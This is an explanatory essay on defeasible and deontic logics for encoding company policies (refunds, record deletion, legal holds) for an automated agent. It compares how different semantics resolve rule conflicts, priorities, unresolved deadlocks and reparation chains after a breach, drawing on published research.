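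Lam and colleagues show the effect of team defeat with an example in which a general and a bishop order a crusader to kill the enemy, while a captain and a priest forbid it. The general outranks the captain and the bishop outranks the priest, but no other pair is ranked. Basic defeasible logic yields the conclusion that the crusader should kill, because the captain and the priest are each outranked by someone who ordered it. ASPIC+ with grounded semantics yields no conclusion about killing. Neither the general nor the priest outranks the other, so the arguments from their orders defeat each other, as do the arguments from the bishop's and the captain's orders. Each of the four arguments is therefore defeated by at least one other, and the grounded extension, which has to start from undefeated arguments, includes none of them.

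Everything provable in the variant with ambiguity propagation and without team defeat is also provable in the basic logic, but the reverse is not true. A company that moved from this cautious variant to the basic logic would therefore gain conclusions and lose none. A reviewer could list the added conclusions, which are those that depend on team defeat or on blocking ambiguity.

None of this covers obligations. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework Based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, build arguments from rules for obligations (O), permissions (P) and definitions. Arguments for O¬refund and P refund attack each other, but arguments for P refund and P¬refund don't. Weak permission is difficult to handle because an argument may depend on the claim that no obligation to do something exists. No rule can establish that claim, since it depends on whether other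 arguments succeed. The framework therefore evaluates an argument together with all the others it needs, in what Governatori and colleagues call an agglomeration set.

The definitions produce a safer result for a flagged refund than the 2012 system did. In that system, a deadlock between r3 and r4 left the refund weakly permitted. In this framework, two arguments that attack each other are neither justified nor rejected, and their conclusions are undetermined. An argument that the refund is weakly permitted is not justified either, because r4's argument attacks it and no justified argument attacks r4's. An agent that needs a justified permission of either kind would therefore wait. The paper illustrates the framework only with small abstract examples. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) is among the later works that cite it.

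### A comparison on three legal texts

In *Legal Representation and Reasoning in Practice* (2018), Batsakis, Baryannis and colleagues encoded the same three cases for three programs: DLV, which runs answer set programming; TOAST, an online version of ASPIC+; and SPINdle, a defeasible logic reasoner.

Batsakis and colleagues' smallest case is about the presumption of innocence. Two equally reliable pieces of evidence conflict over whether a defendant was responsible. A responsible defendant is guilty, any other defendant counts as not guilty, and someone who is not guilty receives compensation. SPINdle concluded that the defendant is not guilty and should receive compensation, which they consider the right answer, but it concluded nothing when set to propagate ambiguity. TOAST accepted both pieces of evidence and drew no conclusion from them. DLV found no solution because the evidence led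 to a contradiction.

In the next case, someone with a licence to evaluate a product publishes the results without approval. All three programs derived the same duties, including a duty to take the results down. SPINdle has deontic operators, but for DLV and TOAST the encoders had to write them into the names of atoms, such as obl_not_publish. As printed in the paper, the DLV rule that lifts the publication ban uses "hasLicense", while the fact and the other rules use "hasLicence", so the program would forbid publication even to a licensee who had approval. The test case couldn't reveal the error because it involved no approval. A language such as Turnip, which makes the encoder declare every term, should catch this kind of slip.

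The largest case, a US regulation on reporting the side effects of new drugs, took 96 rules in each language. All three programs answered within two or three tenths of a second, so speed is no reason to prefer one of them for a rulebook of this size. None of them came with tools to help write the encoding.

The programs also differed when the facts contradicted each other. DLV returned no solution, while TOAST and SPINdle kept running without a warning. If one database lists an account as flagged and another as clear, a refund agent using TOAST or SPINdle would need a separate check to detect the contradiction.

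Batsakis and colleagues favour defeasible logic because its deontic operators make encoding faster and less prone to error. They expect the other two approaches to need more work when legislation changes often. Two of the five, Governatori and Antoniou, had helped develop defeasible logic, so their preference isn't surprising. But their point about operators is easy to check against the printed encodings and seems right. Answer set programming can express a choice between alternatives ("replace the item or refund it"), which none of the three cases needed but some company policies would.

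Defeasible logic looks like the best choice for the refund agent, because the agent needs one answer and a record of the reasoning behind it. Default logic or preferred extensions are more useful earlier, while people are still writing the policies, because they show the policy owners which outcomes remain possible when a priority is missing. Argumentation also suits disputed cases that a person has to decide, because it displays the losing arguments as well as the winning ones. Along with the encoding, the company should record how its chosen system treats ambiguity, team defeat and links between rules, since each of these can change a decision even when no clause changes.

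## Computing which rule prevails

A rulebook with n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules, so 443 rules form 97,903 pairs, too many to rank by hand. Most pairs need no ranking, because defeasible logic uses a priority only between rules with opposite conclusions. For example, clause r1, on deleting records, cannot clash with r3, on refunds. A program can therefore group the rules by conclusion and compare only those with opposite conclusions. If twenty rules allow refunds and five forbid them, there are 100 pairs to compare. The encoder can also drop any pair whose conditions never hold together, such as a rule for business customers and a rule for private ones. Governatori encoded the Australian telecommunications code in 176 rules, which form 15,400 pairs, but it needed only seven priorities.

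A program can calculate many of the remaining priorities from the traditional legal grounds of specificity, rank and date. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, add that a legislator can state explicitly which of two norms prevails. A company can do the same, and an explicit priority should override a calculated one.

### Specificity

One rule is more specific than another if its conditions imply the other's conditions but not the reverse. *The RatioLog Project* (2015), which uses specificity to choose between candidate answers, calls this kind of comparison the traditional common-sense concept. For two rules r and s with opposite conclusions, the test is:

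1. Take the conditions of r as the only facts.
2. Apply the strict rules until they yield nothing new.
3. Check whether the result contains every condition of s.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with r and s exchanged.
5. If only the first check succeeds, add r > s. If only the second succeeds, add s > r. Otherwise add nothing.

The program first assumes r4's conditions, purchase and flagged_account, which include r3's only condition, purchase. It then assumes only purchase and cannot derive flagged_account. It therefore adds r4 > r3. For r1 and r2, it starts once from request and once from hold. Neither leads to the other, so it adds no priority between the two rules.

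Step 2 is there because one condition may imply another only by definition. Prakken (1991), in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law*, gives an example with two rules. Under the first, contracts bind only the parties to them. Under the second, a contract to rent a house also binds the house's later owners. The second rule is narrower only because a house rental contract is a contract, and the encoder has to supply that fact as a strict rule. Prakken then adds an exception to the second rule, for tenants who agreed by contract that later owners would not be bound. The test ranks this third rule above the second without further input from the encoder.

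Step 1 deliberately leaves out the facts of the case. If the program started with the fact that this customer's account is flagged, r3's conditions would lead to r4's as well, both checks would succeed, and r4 would lose its priority in the cases it was written for.

### How the encoding changes the answer

Suppose the encoder reasons that every refund is for a purchase, and shortens r4 to:

r4: flagged_account ⇒ F refund

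This forbids the same refunds as before. But flagged_account doesn't imply purchase, so by removing a condition that looked redundant, the encoder has stopped the test from ranking r4 above r3.

An encoder can also create a priority by adding a condition to a rule. If r2 became "request, hold ⇒ F delete", it would be narrower than r1 and would prevail automatically. But it would no longer protect records that nobody had asked to delete, so a routine clean-up could erase evidence. Policy owners should therefore review the calculated priorities as well as the rules.

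The encoding affects the results even more in systems that compare whole arguments, which may each use several rules. Most of these systems build on a definition that David Poole published in 1985. As Prakken presents it, argument A is more specific than argument B if some possible fact would let B reach its conclusion but would not let A reach either its own conclusion or B's. A is strictly more specific if B is not also more specific than A. *Defeasible Logic Programming* uses an extended version, which prefers arguments that use more information or fewer rules. Splitting a clause into two rules can therefore make it lose to a clause that reaches the opposite conclusion with one.

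Prakken illustrates the difficulty with a wall that has loose bricks and stands near a road. The landlord must deal with maintenance deficiencies, such as loose bricks, and the tenant must deal with dangers, such as loose bricks near a road. Under Ronald Loui's definition, the argument against the tenant prevails because it starts from a narrower set of facts. Poole's definition leaves the conflict open, and Prakken agrees with Poole, because the rule about dangers covers dangers of every kind and its author can't have meant it as an exception to the rule about maintenance. This seems right, and the five-step test gives the same result, because it compares only the two rules that clash, and neither "danger" nor "maintenance deficiency" implies the other.

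*David Poole's Specificity Revised* (2013) points out a more basic defect in Poole's relation, which is that it is not transitive. Argument A can be more specific than B, and B than C, without A being more specific than C, so a program can't use the relation to sort arguments. The paper proposes a corrected relation. The five-step test doesn't need the correction, because implication between conditions is transitive. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) also defines specificity between rules. It shows that if one rule is more specific than another under its definition, Poole's definition gives the same ranking for at least one pair of arguments containing those rules.

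### Source rank

Rank is easier to calculate. The encoder gives each document a level, say 1 for group policies and 2 for procedures, and each rule takes the level of its document. If two rules have opposite conclusions, the one with the lower number prevails. This gives r3 > r4, the reverse of the result from specificity:

| Pair | Specificity | Source rank |
|---|---|---|
| r1 and r2 | No priority | No priority |
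| r3 and r4 | r4 > r3 | r3 > r4 |

Clashes of this kind also occur in law. Governatori and colleagues describe Charlie, an immigrant to Italy with an Italian parent, who applies to join the army under a 1992 law. The army rejects him under an article of the constitution, which ranks higher. His lawyer replies that the 1992 law deals specifically with foreigners who join the army to obtain citizenship. Nobody disputes the facts, the norms or their interpretation, so the outcome depends entirely on whether rank or specificity takes priority.

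The level of a source can also be disputed. In another of their examples, Italian law allows assisted reproduction only for sterile couples, and a fertile couple affected by cystic fibrosis asks for it to have a healthy child. Standard medical practice in 15 European countries would allow it. The Italian judge prefers the statute because medical practice is not a proper legal rule. The European Court of Human Rights then reverses the priority, partly because the rule in the couple's favour now counts as European law. A company would face a similar question if its fraud team issued a procedure that the board had approved.

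Ranking rules by date requires only a timestamp on each rule, but few researchers have done it. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a literature review, found only two studies that took the timing of laws into account. The company's clauses are undated, so r1 and r2 remain tied. Someone has to add r2 > r1 by hand, leave the conflict unresolved, or adopt a blanket rule, such as one that prohibitions always prevail.

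### A fixed order among the criteria

The simplest way to combine criteria is to apply them in a fixed order, using the second only where the first gives no priority. If rank comes first, r3 prevails and the agent pays refunds on flagged accounts, whereas if specificity comes first, r4 prevails and the agent does not pay them.

Putting rank first prevents a junior team from escaping a group policy by writing a narrower clause, but it can also make narrower clauses pointless. r3 covers all purchases, including those on flagged accounts, so it applies whenever r4 does. If r3 always prevails, r4 can never stop a refund, which the fraud team presumably didn't intend when it wrote r4.

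The criteria can also depend on the kind of conflict, as in the calculus of Olson and colleagues. In the following example, the later norm prevails whether or not it is narrower. If someone says that cooking on Monday is optional, and then "you must help cook in the morning", helping on Monday morning is obligatory. If the two statements come in the opposite order, helping is optional.

A fixed order can produce a cycle, in which each rule beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose a company has four levels of documents and these rules:

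g1 (level 1): gift_card ⇒ ¬allowed
g2 (level 2): online ⇒ allowed
g3 (level 3): flagged_account ⇒ ¬allowed
g4 (level 4): gift_card, unused ⇒ allowed

If specificity comes first, g4 > g1, because g4 is narrower. The other opposing pairs merely overlap, so rank decides them, giving g1 > g2, g2 > g3 and g3 > g4. Suppose a customer with a flagged account returns an unused gift card bought online, so that all four rules apply. Each rule, whether for or against the refund, loses to a rule on the other side. Because of team defeat, defeasible logic would derive both "allowed" and "¬allowed". Its definition therefore forbids cycles of priorities, and a program should check calculated priorities for cycles before using them.

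Putting rank first and specificity second can't cause a cycle, because rank settles every conflict between different levels and specificity then orders only rules on the same level. If the company adds date as a third criterion, cycles become possible again, because specificity leaves some pairs of rules on each level unordered, and ordering those pairs by date may complete a cycle.

### Priorities that are themselves conclusions

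A fixed order applies to every conflict in the rulebook, but a company may want rank to prevail in some areas and specificity in others. In that case, it can write the criteria as defeasible rules whose conclusions are priorities. Prakken and Sartor designed a logic for such rules in the 1990s, so that an argument for a priority could be countered like any other argument. They report that other researchers thought a special logic unnecessary, since careful encoding in existing logics could achieve the same effect.

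Horty calls these variable priorities and adds them to default logic in five steps. First, statements such as "r4 > r3" become part of the language. Second, the facts and defaults of a theory may contain these statements, so the theory no longer needs a separate list of priorities. Third, Horty adds two axioms to the facts: if one default prevails over another, the reverse is false, and if x > y and y > z, then x > z. Fourth, each scenario, or candidate set of defaults, has its own priorities, which follow from the facts and the scenario's conclusions. Fifth, a scenario is proper if it passes the earlier test for proper scenarios under its own priorities.

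For the refund, suppose that the Group Refund Policy contains a further clause letting procedures restrict refunds to prevent fraud. The defaults are:

r3: purchase ⇒ allowed
r4: purchase, flagged_account ⇒ ¬allowed
rank: ⇒ r3 > r4
spec: ⇒ r4 > r3
deleg: restriction_clause ⇒ spec > rank

The facts are purchase, flagged_account and restriction_clause. Take the scenario containing r4, spec and deleg. Its conclusions are ¬allowed, r4 > r3 and spec > rank, and with those priorities the five defaults come out as follows:

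| Default | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by r4 | No |
| r4 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| rank | Yes | Yes | Yes, by spec | No |
| spec | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| deleg | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The binding defaults are exactly the ones in the scenario, and the facts trigger all three, so the scenario is proper. It is also the only proper scenario, because nothing opposes deleg and every proper scenario must therefore include it. Deleg puts spec above rank, which puts r4 above r3. The agent therefore refuses the refund, and it can cite in its log the clause of the Refund Policy that allowed a lower-ranking procedure to prevail.

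Without deleg there are two proper scenarios, one with rank and r3 and the other with spec and r4. The company would still have a disagreement, but about the criteria instead of the clauses. If it added a default that opposes deleg, it would need another default to rank those two. To settle the conflict, someone eventually has to write down a priority that nothing opposes.

### Priorities from earlier decisions

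Priorities can also come from past cases. Prakken and Sartor turn a decided case into two opposing rules, one for each side's reasons, and a priority for the side that won. Suppose a manager approved a refund on a flagged account because the goods were faulty and the customer was long-standing:

c1: faulty, long_standing ⇒ allowed
c2: flagged_account ⇒ ¬allowed
c1 > c2

A later customer with the same two reasons and a further one, such as a safety recall, should also get the refund, as long as the flag is again the only reason against it. The earlier decision doesn't settle the case of a new customer with faulty goods, because the first customer's history may have been essential to it. In Horty's later work, which Prakken and Sartor review, a new decision is allowed if the priority it expresses is consistent with the priorities from all earlier cases. The company could therefore either pay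 or refuse the new customer, but its choice would limit what it can decide in later cases.

Courts use this freedom to depart from a precedent without overruling it. Prakken and Sartor cite the case of Olga Monge, whose foreman fired her for refusing to go out with him. Precedents in New Hampshire let employers dismiss employees like her for any reason or none. In 1974 the state's supreme court added an exception for dismissals in bad faith, malice or retaliation. It could do this only because no earlier court had applied the old rule to such facts.

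### Changing priorities when the rules are fixed

People who apply rules often can't change them, but they can argue that one rule should prevail over another. A lawyer can't amend a statute, for example, and a customer service manager can't amend the Group Refund Policy. Governatori and colleagues study what such people can achieve in defeasible logic by changing only the priorities between rules. They distinguish three aims: to stop the program deriving a conclusion, to make it derive the opposite, and to make it derive something it currently doesn't. A defence lawyer has the first aim when raising a reasonable doubt is enough, and the second when trying to prove innocence.

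Changing priorities cannot produce a conclusion that no chain of rules leads to, so no reordering of r1 to r5 would let the agent offer store credit. Nor can it block a conclusion if no rule opposes any step towards it. For other conclusions, Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether a change of priorities can alter the result is NP-complete, although checking one proposed change takes only linear time. For a small rulebook, a program can try every combination of priorities. Each conflicting pair of rules has three settings, since either rule can prevail or neither, so seven pairs have only 2,187 combinations. Forty pairs have about 12 quintillion, which is too many to try.

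Different changes to the priorities may also produce the same result. Suppose rules x1 and x2 allow a refund, y1 and y2 forbid it, and the priorities are x1 > y1 and x2 > y2. To forbid the refund, the company can make y2 prevail over both x1 and x2, or reverse the two existing priorities. The first option relies on y2 alone, so if a new rule later defeats y2, the company has to start again. With the second option, it would only have to add y1 > x2. Governatori and colleagues conclude that none of their revisions introduces a cycle.

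A change that corrects the result in one case can still make it wrong in another. Suppose one rule flags accounts with many refunds, a second clears long-standing customers, and the first prevails. A manager who wants to refund one loyal customer reverses the priority, so the account is no longer flagged, r4 doesn't apply and the refund goes through. But if another clause requires a phone call before anyone changes the address on a flagged account, the reversal also removes that check for every long-standing customer, including one whose account a thief has taken over.

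Governatori and colleagues show that such side effects are hard to rule out in principle. They test their three operations against the AGM postulates, a standard set of conditions for rational belief change named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. One postulate requires that giving up a conclusion never add a new one. Defeasible logic violates it because the abandoned conclusion may have been blocking another, as the flag blocked the refund. Anyone who changes a priority should therefore rerun all the test cases, not just the one that prompted the change.

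Undoing a change can also cause problems, because it may not restore the original priorities. If a conclusion has two possible lines of support, someone who withdraws it and later restores it may strengthen a different line from the one that originally supported it. The conclusion is the same as before, but other cases may have different outcomes. Governatori and colleagues note that keeping a record of every change makes it possible to return to the original priorities.

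## Choosing what to conclude when a conflict stays unresolved

Suppose again that a customer has asked for deletion, the record is under legal hold, and nobody has ranked r1 and r2, so that defeasible logic derives neither duty. That would matter less if no other clause depended on the answer. But when other clauses do, systems that agree about r1 and r2 can disagree about the rest. Four more invented clauses show how:

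- **r6**: the agent may not use a record for analysis if it must delete that record.
- **r7**: the agent must include the records of consenting customers in the quarterly analysis.
- **r8**: if the agent must delete a record, it must take it off the marketing list.
- **r9**: if the agent must keep a record, it must take it off the marketing list.

With the deontic operator on the arrow, they become:

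r6: O delete ⇒O ¬analyse
r7: consent ⇒O analyse
r8: O delete ⇒O leave_list
r9: O ¬delete ⇒O leave_list

### Blocking or propagating ambiguity

Suppose the customer had consented to analysis before asking for deletion. Basic defeasible logic derives:

1. −∂O delete (r2 applies, and r1 does not beat it)
2. −∂O ¬delete (r1 applies, and r2 does not beat it)
3. −∂O ¬analyse (only r6 could establish it, and r6's condition fails by 1)
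4. +∂O analyse (r7 applies, and its only opponent, r6, fails by 1)

The agent must therefore use the record. This approach, called ambiguity blocking, keeps the dispute over deletion from affecting other conclusions, so the logic treats r6 as it would if nobody had asked for deletion.

Ambiguity propagation lets the dispute cast doubt on the analysis too. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, obtain it by changing one clause in a short program that defines the logic. They use a weaker status than proof, called support. A statement has support if a chain of rules leads to it and no rule in the chain loses to a stronger applicable rule. With σ for support and δ for proof in the new logic, the two logics set aside an opposing rule s on different grounds:

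- **Blocking**: the program has shown that some condition of s is not provable (∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a).
- **Propagation**: the program has shown that some condition of s does not even have support (∃a ∈ A(s): −σa).

The other proof conditions stay the same, with δ in place of ∂. The program now derives:

1. +σO delete (r1 applies, and r2 is not stronger)
2. −δO delete (r2 applies, and r1 does not beat it)
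3. −δO analyse (r6 has support by 1, and r7 does not beat it)
4. −δO ¬analyse (r6's condition fails by 2)

Here r6 is too weak to forbid the analysis but strong enough to stop r7, so the agent has no duty either way.

If the company adds r7 > r6, both logics yield the duty to use the record. If it adds r6 > r7, blocking still yields that duty, because r6 never applies. In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken criticizes this kind of result with the example of Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. Quakers are presumably pacifists and Republicans presumably not. Pacifists presumably own no gun, people in Chicago presumably do, and the rule about pacifists is the stronger. A method that immediately drops both arguments about pacifism concludes that Dixon owns a gun. Prakken finds this self-defeating, since a supposedly very sceptical method yields a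 conclusion that less sceptical methods leave open.

Because propagation yields fewer conclusions, Antoniou and colleagues suggest it where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. This seems right for the analysis, because leaving out one customer affects the report little, whereas the agent can't easily remove a record once the analysis is finished.

But drawing fewer conclusions can be less cautious, because some of the missing conclusions are prohibitions. Suppose one clause forbids sending records outside the company, and another permits sending a record to a contractor for destruction if the agent must delete it. Under blocking, the ban stands while the conflict between r1 and r2 is unresolved. Under propagation, the second clause has enough support to prevent the ban from being concluded. Sending the record is then weakly permitted, meaning that no norm forbids it, and an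 agent allowed to do anything weakly permitted could send evidence in a lawsuit to be destroyed.

### Using both treatments in one rulebook

Governatori and Rotolo (*Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, 2023) argue that the law sometimes needs ambiguity blocking and sometimes ambiguity propagation. One of their examples resembles the presumption-of-innocence case that Batsakis and colleagues ran on three programs, except that in their example nobody receives compensation by default.

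Governatori and Rotolo object that under ambiguity blocking, the defendant receives compensation even though half the evidence still points to guilt, while under ambiguity propagation, even the verdict stays open. They want to block the ambiguity when deciding the verdict and propagate it when deciding compensation, so that the defendant is acquitted but not compensated. Batsakis and colleagues, who included Governatori, had counted compensation as the right answer, so intuitions about this case are not very stable.

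One can get the mixed result by marking a condition with the standard of proof it needs, a method from *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017). The paper associates propagation with proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the compensation rule requires innocence by that standard, the rule doesn't apply here, and the default of no compensation prevails.

The company could use such a mark in r6:

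r6: +σO delete ⇒O ¬analyse

The rule now applies whenever there is an undefeated case for deletion, even a disputed one. Together with r6 > r7, it forbids the analysis until someone settles the dispute, while the other rules still use ambiguity blocking. Neither ambiguity blocking nor ambiguity propagation produces this ban by itself.

A program that implements the 2023 logic's definition for propagation as printed would let a rule defeat any opponent that is not stronger than it. Rules r1 and r2 would then defeat each other, and the agent would have both duties. The version by Antoniou and colleagues avoids this by requiring the defeating rule to be stronger.

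### Floating conclusions

Whichever of r1 and r2 prevails, the record must leave the marketing list, under r8 in one case and r9 in the other. This is a floating conclusion, meaning that every extension supports it, but each for a reason the others reject. Defeasible logic doesn't derive it under either treatment of ambiguity, because it can prove neither "O delete" nor "O ¬delete", so neither r8 nor r9 applies. Grounded semantics doesn't yield it either, so under both approaches the customer, who has asked the company to erase everything, keeps receiving its advertising.

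Methods that produce several extensions leave more choice about what to conclude, and *Skepticism and floating conclusions* (Horty, 2002) sets out the options. A credulous reasoner either picks one extension arbitrarily or accepts whatever appears in at least one. The second policy would give the agent both a duty to delete the record and a duty to keep it. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the extensions share, which can mean either shared arguments or shared conclusions. Here both extensions support leaving the list, but through different arguments, so only a sceptical reasoner who compares conclusions accepts that conclusion.

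Horty disagrees with the many researchers who had assumed that comparing conclusions was correct. He gives the example of someone whose parents are both dying and each have half a million dollars. This person receives a letter from a brother, who writes that he will inherit their father's money and the recipient will inherit their mother's. A sister writes that she will inherit their mother's money and the recipient will inherit their father's. Both siblings have always been reliable. Should the recipient put down a large deposit on a yacht, if the deposit will be lost unless half a million dollars arrives within six weeks?

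Both letters support the purchase, but each contradicts the other's reason for it. At least one sibling must be wrong, so it is easy to imagine that both are and that the reader will inherit nothing. Horty asks whether the second letter should make the reader any less confident than the first letter alone. If so, a floating conclusion is less secure than one supported by a common argument, and a sceptic may reasonably reject it. Horty also points out that the usual view assumes one of the extensions must be correct. Each extension is what some credulous reasoner would believe, and Horty sees no reason for a sceptic to assume that one of those reasoners is right.

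Prakken replies that such examples contain unstated information. When two witnesses contradict each other, there is reason to doubt both. Encoding that reason as an undercutting rule removes both arguments, so no floating conclusion arises. Other cases contain no such reason for doubt. Someone born in Holland with a Norwegian name is presumably either Dutch or Norwegian, and presumably likes ice skating either way. Similarly, if two readings of a legal norm both make a person liable, Prakken sees no reason for the judge to choose between them.

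This reply works, but it leaves the encoder to work out when an undercutting rule is missing. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, try to say when. They test five explanations against ten examples, find that none fits them all, and combine two. One should accept a floating conclusion by default, but reject it in two situations:

- A compromise between the conflicting claims is plausible, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If Carol works in College Park and her spouse works in Alexandria, they may well live in Washington, which lies between, so one shouldn't conclude that she lives in one of the first two.
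- The conflict discredits the sources. If one witness says that Peter stabbed the victim and another that he shot the victim, one shouldn't conclude that Peter was the killer.

Schuster and colleagues judged the examples by their own intuitions and those of people they asked informally, mostly academics. They acknowledge that the answer can depend on the legal system. Suppose the police find stolen jewellery in the car of a man who either stole it or knowingly bought it from a thief. According to Schuster and colleagues, German law lets a court convict him of the lesser offence, but Dutch law requires evidence of which offence he committed.

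By their test, the agent should take the record off the marketing list. The conflict between r1 and r2 doesn't discredit either policy, since both teams meant what they wrote. The obvious compromise is to lock the record in an archive that only the lawyers can open, which would presumably take it off the marketing list too. There is still a small chance that neither duty exists, for example if a stranger sent the request and a clerk entered the hold under the wrong name.

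A company that uses defeasible logic can get the same result by adding a clause that removes from the list any record that has both a request and a hold. The conclusion then has one argument of its own, which doesn't depend on whether the request or the hold prevails. This is probably better than changing the semantics for a few cases, but someone has to notice each case.

### Whether a deadlock permits the agent to act

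In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins consider three answers to whether an agent with no duty to delete or keep the record may delete it: deleting and keeping are both permitted, neither is permitted, or the law has a gap. They favour the first. The second would make every option illegal, which they think unacceptable because real legal systems have principles for resolving conflicts. They reject the gap because another norm may depend on whether deleting is permitted, and a judge who has to apply that norm generally can't refuse to decide.

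These arguments are weaker for a company's agent. The conflict between r1 and r2 remains open because the company's principles for resolving conflicts did not settle it. An agent, unlike a judge, can pass the case to someone else. The first answer is also risky, because an agent with permission to delete could destroy evidence that the company must preserve.

Many systems don't give the first answer. In *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, Governatori (2024) proves that two conflicting obligations yield no weak permission under well-founded, grounded or stable semantics, if stable semantics accepts only what all stable extensions share. With r1 and r2, one stable extension contains a duty to delete and therefore permits deletion, while the other contains a duty to keep and therefore permits keeping. Neither permission is in both stable extensions, and the grounded extension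 contains neither.

*Deontic Argumentation* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2025) presents a semantics that does yield weak permissions. It assumes an argument for the weak permission of every act, and accepts that argument after rejecting every argument for the opposite duty. For r1 and r2 this takes three rounds. The program first accepts the request and the hold as facts. It then rejects the arguments for both duties, because each conflicts with a rule whose conditions hold. Finally, it accepts the permissions to delete and to keep.

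Whether a system treats a deadlock as a permission may affect what other norms require. In 2019 the Italian government banned the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 from its waters, while maritime law obliged the ship to help migrants in distress. An Italian court held that maritime law prevailed, but Governatori supposes that neither did, and that a ship permitted not to help must alert the authorities and keep clear. A captain who alerts them but stays nearby then breaks the law if the deadlock creates that permission, but not otherwise. If the rule instead covers any ship that has no duty to help, Governatori argues that the captain must keep clear in either case. Policy writers can therefore avoid some of this uncertainty by writing "has no duty to" instead of "may" when that is what they mean.

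Governatori and Rotolo (2023) describe a harsher variant in which an official who forces the ship to carry out a rescue commits a crime if the ship was permitted to refrain. The official could then go to prison because of a permission that arose only from the unresolved conflict. They call such a permission afflictive and hold that criminal law should not derive it, though the official could still be punished for overriding an explicit permission, such as one to refrain during storms. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't penalize a customer based on a permission that exists only because two of its policies conflict.

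### Choosing by the cost of a mistake

Horty considers the objection that the yacht example depends on the size of the deposit, since many people would pay a deposit of one dollar. He replies that logics would then have to sort conclusions into several grades instead of two. That would be a large change for logicians, but a company can simply treat some acts differently from others.

Let p be the probability that an act is wrong, W the harm from doing it wrongly, and R the harm from wrongly refusing to do it. Acting does less harm on average than refusing when pW < (1 − p)R, or p < R/(W + R). Suppose that destroying evidence would do the company 99 times as much harm as deleting a record late. The agent should then delete the record only if there is less than a 1% chance that the hold prevails. Two clauses of equal rank give it no basis for such confidence, so it should keep the record and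 ask a person. If wrongly leaving the customer on the marketing list does nine times as much harm as wrongly removing them, the agent should remove them unless the chance that removal is wrong is 90% or more.

Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but rough estimates are enough to choose a default for each kind of act. If a wrong permission would do a lot of harm, as with deletions and large payments, the agent should act only when a prevailing rule permits it, and should treat a deadlock as a reason to stop. Ambiguity blocking is the better default when a wrong refusal would do a lot of harm, as with answering a complaint on time, because an unresolved dispute about something else shouldn't suspend the duty.

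### Finding out which semantics a system uses

A supplier may not state how its system treats unresolved conflicts. The type of system gives a hint. According to *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011), most forms of defeasible logic block ambiguity, whereas the well-founded semantics for logic programs propagates it. A reviewer can find out more by entering r1, r2 and r6 to r9 without priorities, with a request, a hold and consent as the facts:

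| System | Delete or keep | Use in analysis | Leave the marketing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic, blocking | No conclusion | Duty | No conclusion |
| Defeasible logic, propagating | No conclusion | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Grounded semantics | No conclusion | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Conclusions shared by all preferred extensions | No conclusion | No conclusion | Duty |
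| One preferred extension, picked arbitrarily | One of the two | Varies | Duty |

The reviewer should also ask whether the agent may delete the record, since two systems with the same duties can differ on permissions. If a system does choose between deleting and keeping the record, entering the rules in a different order may show whether the choice was arbitrary. If the choice stays the same, the system may be applying a priority that nobody at the company wrote.

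As a control, the reviewer can add r2 > r1 and run the case again. Every system in the table should now conclude that the agent must keep the record, use it in the analysis and take it off the marketing list. If one doesn't, the encoding probably contains a mistake, and the first results are weak evidence about the semantics.

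## Encoding what is due after a breach

Once the company has ranked r1 and r2, the agent can work out whether it must delete a record. It may still miss the deadline, and r5 covers that case. Company policies contain many contrary-to-duty obligations like this. A security policy forbids leaks but also requires an incident report after one, and a quality manual requires corrective action when a product falls below its standard. Most people neglect their duties from time to time, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and it still matters what they do next. Legislators write rules in the same way. An Australian act, one of the examples in the 2012 paper by Governatori and colleagues, bans unlicensed credit business and sets a penalty of 2,000 penalty units for it in the same section.

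### Reparation chains

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, put a duty and its remedies into the conclusion of a single rule, joined by the sign ⊗, as in the encoding of the Italian homicide law. For r1 and r5 this gives:

chain: request ⇒O delete ⊗ notify ⊗ report

Each duty after the first becomes due only if the agent breaches the one before it, so ⊗ differs from an ordinary "or".

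To keep each clause traceable, the encoder can write r1 and r5 as separate rules and let a program build the chain. If one rule requires A under conditions Γ, and another requires C under conditions Δ and ¬A, the program infers that Γ and Δ together require A ⊗ C. It should build every chain before it discards redundant rules, because one of those rules may be needed for another chain. Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, later showed that a substantial fragment of this logic translates into classical modal logic, so within that fragment ⊗ is mostly a convenience.

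In the 2012 system of Governatori and colleagues, an element of a chain comes into force when:

1. the conditions of the rule hold;
2. for every earlier element c, the program has derived +∂O c, and c is not among the facts;
3. every rule for the opposite is inapplicable or beaten, as for any other obligation.

The program discards the rest of the chain if it proves that an earlier duty was not in force (−∂O c) or finds that the agent has already met it.

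Condition 2 treats a missing fact as a breach, so the chain needs dates. Without them, a program that ran on 10 March and found no deletion would already conclude that the agent must notify the customer.

### Adding the dates

For a request on 1 March, the chain works like this:

| Duty | Comes into force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| delete | 1 March | 31 March |
| notify | 1 April, if the record still exists | 5 April |
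| report | 6 April, if the agent has sent no notice | Not stated |

The encoder should ask the privacy team for the missing deadline. The encoder should also keep the dates out of the atoms, since r2's "¬delete" is not the negation of "delete_by_31_March".

Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, attach times to the rules instead. Adapted from their rules for a 30-day invoice, r1 and the first half of r5 become:

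start: request:t ⇒ O delete:[t, max]
end: O delete:t, delete:t ⇝ ¬O delete:[t+1, max]
breach: request:t, O delete:t+31 ⇒ breach:t+31
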